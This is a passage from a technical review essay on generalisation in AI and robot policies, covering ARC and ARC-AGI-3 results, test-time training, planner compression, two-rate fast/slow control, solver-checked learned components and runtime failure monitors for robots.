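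*Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (2024) describes how to get training data from the puzzle being solved. If the puzzle has three example pairs, the method hides the answer to one and trains the model to predict it from the other two. It does this for each pair and makes ten versions of each exercise by swapping colours and rotating the grids, which gives 30 exercises without using the answer to the real question.

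*Test-Time Warmup for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Akyürek and co-authors improved their results on ARC sixfold by training a small set of extra weights for each puzzle, which they then discarded. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) reports a 2.6-fold gain on ARC's private puzzles from a simpler method, which solves several altered versions of a puzzle, reverses the alterations and takes a vote. Updating the weights gave a further threefold gain.

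*ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report by the organisers of the ARC competition, predicted that test-time training would become the main way language models handle tasks outside their original training. So far, other methods have scored higher. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the test, at 20 cents per puzzle (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model that reasons before answering, scored 95.8% at 50 cents per puzzle.

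Test-time training of this kind also needs worked examples. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen usually has none, so it has to try actions to learn what they do.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests this kind of learning with 135 simple turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and must discover both the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring, which rewards players who need few actions. The score for each level is

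(human actions / AI actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1, where the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that needs 20 actions where the person needed 10 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Reasoning between actions is free.

People solved every game, while the best model tested at the launch in March 2026 scored 0.37%. Scores then rose quickly:

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
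|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model | November | 54.9% | 98.2% |

The adapted setup improves the model's memory and contains no hints about the games. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders report that the standard setup, as it was in July, deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record became too long. When Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and replaced old material with summaries, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

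The same change made more difference to GPT-6 Astra than extra reasoning did. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 96.7% in the adapted setup with reasoning set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the standard setup with reasoning at the highest setting. The adapted setup was also cheaper for GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes ARC Prize's figures for the full test, which were $4,100 in the adapted setup and $24,200 in the standard one. For comparison, ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted.

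ARC Prize now reports both scores. It considers the standard setup a fair way to compare companies, because every model gets the same interface and writes its own notes. The adapted score is closer to the performance a user would get.

Both setups differ from a program written for particular games. The Decoder reports that when researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a hand-built program of this kind, it scored 97.1% on a game the researchers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. That system was tuned to its task, even though it contained a general-purpose model.

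GPT-6 Astra kept notes on where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next, in a shorthand it made up for each game. ARC Prize describes these notes as a compact symbolic world model. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In another setup, which let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added a model of the moving guards, and compared its predictions with what happened on screen. This is the kind of planner that engineers in the previous section built by hand. Writing a program also avoids the instability in the shortest-path study, because a correct search program works for paths of any length that the computer has time to search.

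The games are still much simpler than a kitchen. Their rules involve no chance and their goals are fixed. ARC Prize does not regard a perfect score as proof of general intelligence. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of the field, calls the model impressive but considers its robustness the main open question.

### Getting the same question right every time

Robustness includes giving the right answer again when somebody repeats or rephrases the question. If a model has an 80% chance of success on each independent attempt, it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but only a 51% chance of succeeding in all three. The first figure matters for a mathematician who can check each proof, and the second for a robot that carries glasses and must succeed every time. In *System 2 thinking in OpenAI's o1-preview model* (2024), OpenAI's o1-preview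 and GPT-4o sometimes gave a wrong answer to an exam question that they had earlier got right.

*CausalDS* (2026), a test of data-analysis agents, ran twelve models three times each. The models differed much more in how often they succeeded in all three runs than in how often they succeeded at least once. Mistakes in data analysis recurred in all three runs about half the time, and mistakes in reasoning did so about a third of the time.

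### Whether any test is outside the training data

For the models in the shortest-path study, one can say exactly what was new, but outsiders do not know what GPT-6.2 Astra trained on.

Testers can at least make sure that the answers were not in the training data. They can use newer questions, as *System 2 thinking in OpenAI's o1-preview model* did when it repeated its experiment with a mathematics exam that appeared in May 2024, after the models' training data ended in October 2023. They can also keep the questions secret, as ARC Prize does with its private puzzles.

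Neither method rules out practice on similar questions. A new exam usually follows the pattern of old ones, so its questions may be new draws from a familiar distribution. ARC Prize has published 25 of its games, and a developer could generate thousands like them for training. No public evidence shows that this explains the recent scores, but a secret test set would not reveal such training.

Almost nothing is outside the distribution of a model trained on much of the internet if "the distribution" includes everything one could build from parts found online. But under that definition, being inside the distribution doesn't predict whether the model will succeed. In the robot example, the 70 missing pairs of object and position also consist of familiar parts, and a policy can still fail on all of them.

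A more useful approach is to measure how performance changes as a task moves away from a known starting point. Tong and colleagues varied path length, and Chu and colleagues varied the value of a king. Even without knowing a commercial model's training data, testers can change the rules of a game step by step and count how many actions the model needs to adapt.

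## The cost of generality and ways to join fast policies with slower computation

Making a policy more general can require more training, take more time per decision, or lower performance on the original task. The table gives an example of each from studies discussed earlier.

| Possible cost | Setting | Narrow or fast system | Broader or slower system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | CoinRun, success on new levels | 66.6% (100 training levels) | 97.8% (16,000 training levels) |
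| Time per decision | Doors that open in different ways | 0.002 s (no adaptation) | 0.052 s (SCOUT, five adjustments) |
| Original task | Standard LIBERO tasks | 96.9% (π₀.₅) | 74.4% (reasoning model) |
| Original task | Drone racing | Single-track policies | Generalist, 14.5% slower |

The more general CoinRun policy needed more levels than the other, but both trained for the same number of steps. Training takes a lot of computation when a slow expert has to label every example, as Stockfish did for Ruoss and colleagues' chess network.

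### A two-second planner and a 20-millisecond limit

A robot controller that must send 50 commands a second has 20 milliseconds to compute each one. A policy that takes 10 milliseconds meets this limit, but a planner that takes 2 seconds would miss 100 commands while computing one decision.

The robot could follow the previous plan in the meantime, but each plan would then need 100 commands. If the planner starts from an observation at time 0, the robot begins the new plan at 2 seconds and finishes it at 4 seconds, so the last command relies on an observation almost 4 seconds old. That delay may be acceptable for an arm moving through empty space, but not for one holding a mug that has started to slip.

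Training a network to copy the planner can soon save more computing time than the training uses. Suppose training takes 20 minutes and the network then needs 10 milliseconds per decision instead of the planner's 2 seconds. Each decision saves 1.99 seconds, so on the same hardware the savings equal the training time after 1,200 / 1.99 ≈ 603 decisions, or about 12 seconds of control at about 50 decisions per second.

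### Compressing a planner into a network

*Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (Nguyen, Xu and Huang, 2026) reports a training time of roughly twenty minutes for each environment. Nguyen, Xu and Huang started with LeWorldModel, one of the models Nam and colleagues tested. Its usual planner, the cross-entropy method, needs 45,000 predictions per plan.

They replaced this search with an inverse-dynamics controller, a network that works out which action leads from one state towards another. Its inputs are the world model's internal states for the current image and the goal image, plus the number of steps left. It trains on pairs of images from the same recording, with the later image as the goal, and learns to output the action recorded at the earlier one. An earlier version planned along a straight line between the two internal states. It could identify the action between neighbouring states almost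 perfectly but planned badly because the line did not give a valid path between distant states.

Two other methods keep the world model in use while the agent acts. *LeFlow* (Huang, Shangguan and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to propose 64 paths of internal states from the present to the goal. A second network turns each path into actions, the world model predicts where those actions would lead, and the agent follows the best candidate. Without this check, success at moving a two-joint arm to a target (Reacher) fell from 87.5% to 77.0%.

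In *LePlanner*, Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) train a network to propose a plan, then revise it three times using the world model's predictions. This takes 20 predictions per plan instead of 45,000.

| | Search | Inverse-dynamics controller | LeFlow | LePlanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room (navigation) | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Push-T | 89% | 85% | 95% | 94.5% |
| Reacher | 68% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
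| Cube (robot arm) | 73% | 99% | 100% | 82–92% |
| Speed-up over search | – | 100–130× per decision | 4.5–14.4× per evaluation | 3–49× per episode |

The first speed-up covers only the time to choose actions, whereas LeFlow's also includes the time to simulate and draw the environment. Over whole episodes, the inverse-dynamics controller was about 33 times as fast as search on Push-T and 8 times as fast on Reacher. LePlanner's 94.5% on Push-T is the average over eleven sets of test episodes. Bansal and colleagues' headline figure of 98% comes from one they selected from those eleven sets.

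A compressed planner can beat the search it replaces. One possible reason is that the inverse-dynamics controller receives a new image after every action, while the search carries out 25 actions before replanning. But replanning more often does not always help the search. When Bansal and colleagues made it replan after every five actions, its success rate on Push-T fell from 90% to 34%. The recordings probably also help the networks by steering them towards actions that the world model predicts well.

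Compression can also create new faults. The first version of LePlanner learned to reach the goal at the end of its plan. When the agent carried out only the first part and then replanned, each new plan postponed its arrival, so it kept approaching the goal without reaching it. It succeeded in 52% of episodes, compared with 88% when it carried out whole plans. Bansal and colleagues then trained LePlanner to arrive as early as the recorded agent had, which raised success with replanning from 52% to 94%. Extra revisions improved the predicted result up to the fifth and worsened it from the sixth.

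None of the three studies tested its planner outside the training distribution. The held-back test episodes came from the same datasets as the training episodes, and each goal was a later image from the same episode. The inverse-dynamics controller's success on Push-T fell from 94% for goals 5 steps away to 70% for goals 50 steps away, even though its training covered both the task and that distance.

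New tasks would probably be harder. With its full search, LeWorldModel succeeded in only 27% of Nam and colleagues' Avoid-T trials. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) reports that planning success dropped sharply for most of the world models it tested, even after mild changes to a scene. A compressed planner has these weaknesses too and can add its own. For instance, the inverse-dynamics controller copies actions from recordings in which agents nearly always approach the block, so it has little chance to learn how to avoid the block.

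In *Amortized Feedback Planning*, Huh (2026) compresses a different kind of planning, in which later actions depend on later observations. In one task, a vehicle must dock and can use power to get a more accurate position reading. A planner that fixes all its later thrusts in advance assigns no value to a better reading, so it never uses power to get one and docks in about 36% of episodes. A planner that chooses rules for reacting to later readings docks in 82%.

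Huh starts with an ordinary trained policy and improves it, working backwards from the last decision. At each sampled state, the method simulates the rest of the episode using the improved later decisions, adjusts the current action to lower the expected cost, and fits a function to the adjusted actions. In the same docking task, the resulting policy succeeded in 83% of episodes.

The finished policies choose an action in a few microseconds, while the planners that react to later readings take 0.7 to 2.7 seconds. Huh warns against treating the ratio of these times as a speed-up, because they were measured on different hardware. In a thrust-control task, the policies' costs were within 0.53% of the planner's. The gap was larger on a simulated robot arm, which reached its goal in 59.2% of episodes with the policy and 66.0% with the planner. Huh tested the policies only on the systems their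 models describe.

### Running two parts at different rates

A robot can also use both methods at once. In the 50-command example, the policy would send every command while the planner, on its own processor, updated the subgoal every 100 commands. *UniFS* (2026) gives typical rates of 1 to 5 updates a second for the slow part and 20 to 50 for the fast part. The fast part acts on outdated guidance if the gap between the rates is too large, and the arrangement saves little time if the gap is too small.

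A slow part can guide a fast part in several ways. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models for Embodied Manipulation* (2025) describes one system whose slow part sends the fast part written descriptions and prompts, and another whose slow part sends lists of numbers. *Fast-in-Slow* (2025) puts both parts in one network. The slow part processes the instruction and images, and its output guides the fast part for several steps. The fast part also receives a new image at every step. In *LaST₀* (2026), the slow part runs once every two, four or eight steps.

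Zhang (2026), in *When to Ask for Help*, asks when calling the slow part is worth the cost. The answer is to call it when

(probability that the fast policy is going wrong) × (expected gain from a correction) > cost of the call.

If the fast policy is equally likely to go wrong at every step, regular calls are best. Let *c* be the cost of a call, π the probability of going wrong at each step, and *w* the cost of each step until the next call corrects the error. With a call every *k* steps, the average cost per step is about *c*/*k* + *w*π*k*/2, which is lowest at

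*k* = √(2*c* / (*w*π)).

For *c* = 1, *w* = 2 and π = 0.01, the best interval is 10 steps. If *c* is 100 times as large, the best interval grows only tenfold, to 100 steps. When errors are concentrated in certain situations, a trigger that responds to the situation can do better than calls at regular intervals.

The time or money a slow step takes, relative to a fast one, varies widely between systems. Zhang measured 52 milliseconds for a slow update and 55 for a fast action in Fast-in-Slow on one graphics processor, so even a perfect trigger would save little. Published control rates for Hume, another two-rate system, imply that a slow step takes about 22 times as long as a fast one. RoboICL calls a large language model over the internet, and reported prices imply that a slow step costs about 1,000 times as much as a fast one.

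A developer's control-rate figure measures how quickly a system acts, but not whether the slow part improves its success. Testing that requires running the fast policy alone on the same tasks. Zhang did this with OpenVLA as the fast policy and, as the slow part, a vision-language model that rewrote its subgoals. On one group of LIBERO tasks, OpenVLA succeeded 58% of the time alone and 43% with the rewriting. On another group, rewriting lowered success by 42 percentage points. When the system could undo an unhelpful rewrite, it only matched OpenVLA alone on that second group.

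The trigger had called the slow model in line with the rule, so the timing did not cause the problem. Other researchers found that OpenVLA and related models often ignore instructions or respond badly when they are reworded, which may partly explain it. A slow planner can help only if the fast policy can carry out the subgoals it receives, as World Action Planner's grasping policy usually could.

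### Putting a learned policy inside an algorithm that checks its answer

An algorithm that can recognise a correct answer limits the harm a learned component can do. Oshin, Ghosh and Theodorou (2026), in *Scalable Deep Unfolding of Conic Optimizers*, apply this idea to conic programs, a broad class of optimisation problems common in robot control. Such a program looks for the *x* that minimises

½*x*ᵀ*Px* + *q*ᵀ*x*, subject to *Ax* + *s* = *b*, with *s* in *K*.

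For example, *x* could list a vehicle's planned thrusts, and the constraints could limit them. *K* is a cone, a set in which multiplying any point by a positive number gives a point still in the set.

The solver COSMO repeats a fixed cycle of calculations until two errors are small enough, one for violating the constraints and one for falling short of the best solution. Its speed depends on settings that engineers normally tune by hand. Oshin and colleagues trained a small network to choose these settings in every cycle, based on the current state of the calculation. The stopping test does not depend on the network, so poor settings can waste time but cannot make the solver accept a wrong answer.

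The networks were trained on about 100 problems of each type, then tested on larger ones without retraining. The table shows the resulting speedup over the solver's best hand-tuned version.

| Problem | Training size | 5 times larger | 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing a network into two groups (max cut) | 2.02 | 1.96 | 1.76 |
| Estimating a state from unreliable readings | 5.49 | 4.58 | 3.67 |
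| Control under uncertainty | 3.16 | 2.59 | 2.16 |

Measured in cycles instead of time, the speed-up reached 12.5 at the training size and ranged from 1.9 to 6.7 on the larger problems. The solver succeeded on every instance both with the network and with hand tuning, so the generality came from the algorithm, and the network only made it faster. In the state-estimation problem, the number of cycles with the network rose from 25 to 66 as the size grew tenfold, while the hand-tuned solver always needed about 320. The network's imperfect generalisation therefore reduced the speed-up on these larger problems but did not lead to any wrong answers.

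The check does not guarantee an answer in time. On a harder set of 20 steering problems with time limits, COSMO solved 16 with the network and 4 without it, while a rival solver solved 12. The check also applies only to the problem as stated. If the equations assume a dry floor, a correct solution can still make the robot slide on a wet one. LeFlow's check is even weaker, because it relies on a learned world model that may be wrong in the same situations as the proposals.

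### Detecting unfamiliar situations

A robot can also use its fast policy in familiar conditions and switch to something else when a monitor raises an alarm. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) argues that robots will still need this as policies improve, because they will inevitably meet unfamiliar situations outside controlled settings.

Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026), in *RAPT*, built a monitor for a humanoid robot. A network learns in simulation what normal readings from the robot's body look like, such as joint positions and speeds. For each new reading *i*, it calculates a surprise score ℓᵢ, which is high when the reading would be improbable in normal operation. The monitor raises an alarm if

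ℓᵢ > (highest normal score for *i*) + 5σᵢ

for any reading, where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the normal scores. A similar threshold for the average over all readings catches changes that affect many of them slightly. If the highest normal score is 4 and σᵢ is 0.5, the alarm threshold is 6.5. The check takes 1.6 milliseconds, so it would fit into the 10 milliseconds that the policy in the earlier example leaves free.

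A lower threshold lets the monitor catch more anomalies but causes more false alarms. With the threshold set so that 0.5% of normal episodes caused a false alarm, the monitor caught 67% to 75% of the anomalies in four simulated tasks. On the real robot, it caught 89%.

When real problems are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that many of the alarms are false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 episodes are abnormal and the monitor catches 70 of them. If it also raises about 50 false alarms in the other 9,900 episodes, about two in five of its alarms are false.

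The failure detector in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) measures how unfamiliar the observations are and how uncertain the policy's actions are. Requiring both signals to exceed their thresholds reduces false alarms, and the detector still predicted 91% of failures. Raising an alarm when either signal exceeds its threshold gives earlier warnings and misses fewer failures, which may be preferable when a failure could injure somebody.

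A shift that makes a policy fail can also make its detector miss the failure. A detector that relies on the policy's uncertainty will miss cases where the policy is confidently wrong. One that monitors only the robot's body may fail to flag a smooth reach for where the salad dressing used to be, because the movement is normal.

Conformal prediction is a common way to set a threshold from calibration data so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate. This guarantee assumes that later data are exchangeable with the calibration data, which roughly means that they come from the same distribution. Even a harmless change, such as new lighting, can break this assumption and push false alarms well above the chosen rate.

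Evaluations can also overstate how well detectors work. In 929 recorded runs of RoboICL, Zhang tried to predict failure from the pattern of calls to the slow model. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, accuracy was 0.93 when the calculation used the whole run, but 0.62 when it used only the information available at the time of the prediction.

### What to switch to

An alarm is useful only if the robot has a better action to switch to. Munn and colleagues' humanoid can stop safely, perform a controlled fall or try to recover. A robot arm can often hold still for two seconds while a planner works, but a humanoid in mid-step cannot.

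A slower planner is not automatically safer, because its world model may also be unreliable in an unfamiliar situation. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) distinguishes two ways such planners fail. Sometimes the search misses a good plan that the model would score highly, and a larger search can help. In other cases the model gives bad plans high scores, and a larger search makes the results worse because it finds more of the actions that the model overrates. This second failure occurred with two world models trained on real-robot data and tested in a simulated kitchen.

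A verified backup controller depends less on learned predictions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a system by Musau and co-authors that repeatedly calculates which states a vehicle could soon reach. If any of them is unsafe, a safety controller takes over from the learned policy. The method only needs to detect dangerous future states, so it can work without recognising that an image is unfamiliar. Its guarantee holds as long as the equations of motion are accurate enough, so a wet floor could invalidate it too. A backup controller can also be very limited, since it may only have to stop the vehicle.

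### When a task-tuned policy is the better choice

The LIBERO results allow a rough estimate of how much change justifies a more general system. Suppose a share *x* of requests are new tasks in familiar scenes and the rest are standard ones. With the success rates reported earlier, π₀.₅ (left) and the reasoning model (right) do equally well on average when

96.9(1 − *x*) + 0.75*x* = 74.4(1 − *x*) + 57.4*x*,

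which gives *x* ≈ 0.28. Below that share, the faster and narrower model succeeds more often overall. The calculation treats all failures as equally costly, however, and a robot that confidently carries out the wrong task may do more damage than one that drops an object.

A task-tuned policy therefore suits a closed and stable environment, such as a fenced production cell with fixed parts and lighting, where engineers can test nearly everything the robot will meet. Tuning is also easier to justify when the policy will be used often. Oshin and colleagues train a separate network for each family of problems, and point out that users have to solve many problems with it to justify the training.

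The environment also needs monitoring, because even a fenced cell changes when a supplier alters a part or a camera slips. Simple sensors that measure the part and check the camera's position can detect such changes without relying on the policy. The robot can then stop until engineers have retrained the policy. This makes sense if stops are rare and cause little disruption, but a household robot that receives new requests every day would stop often, and the stops would be disruptive.
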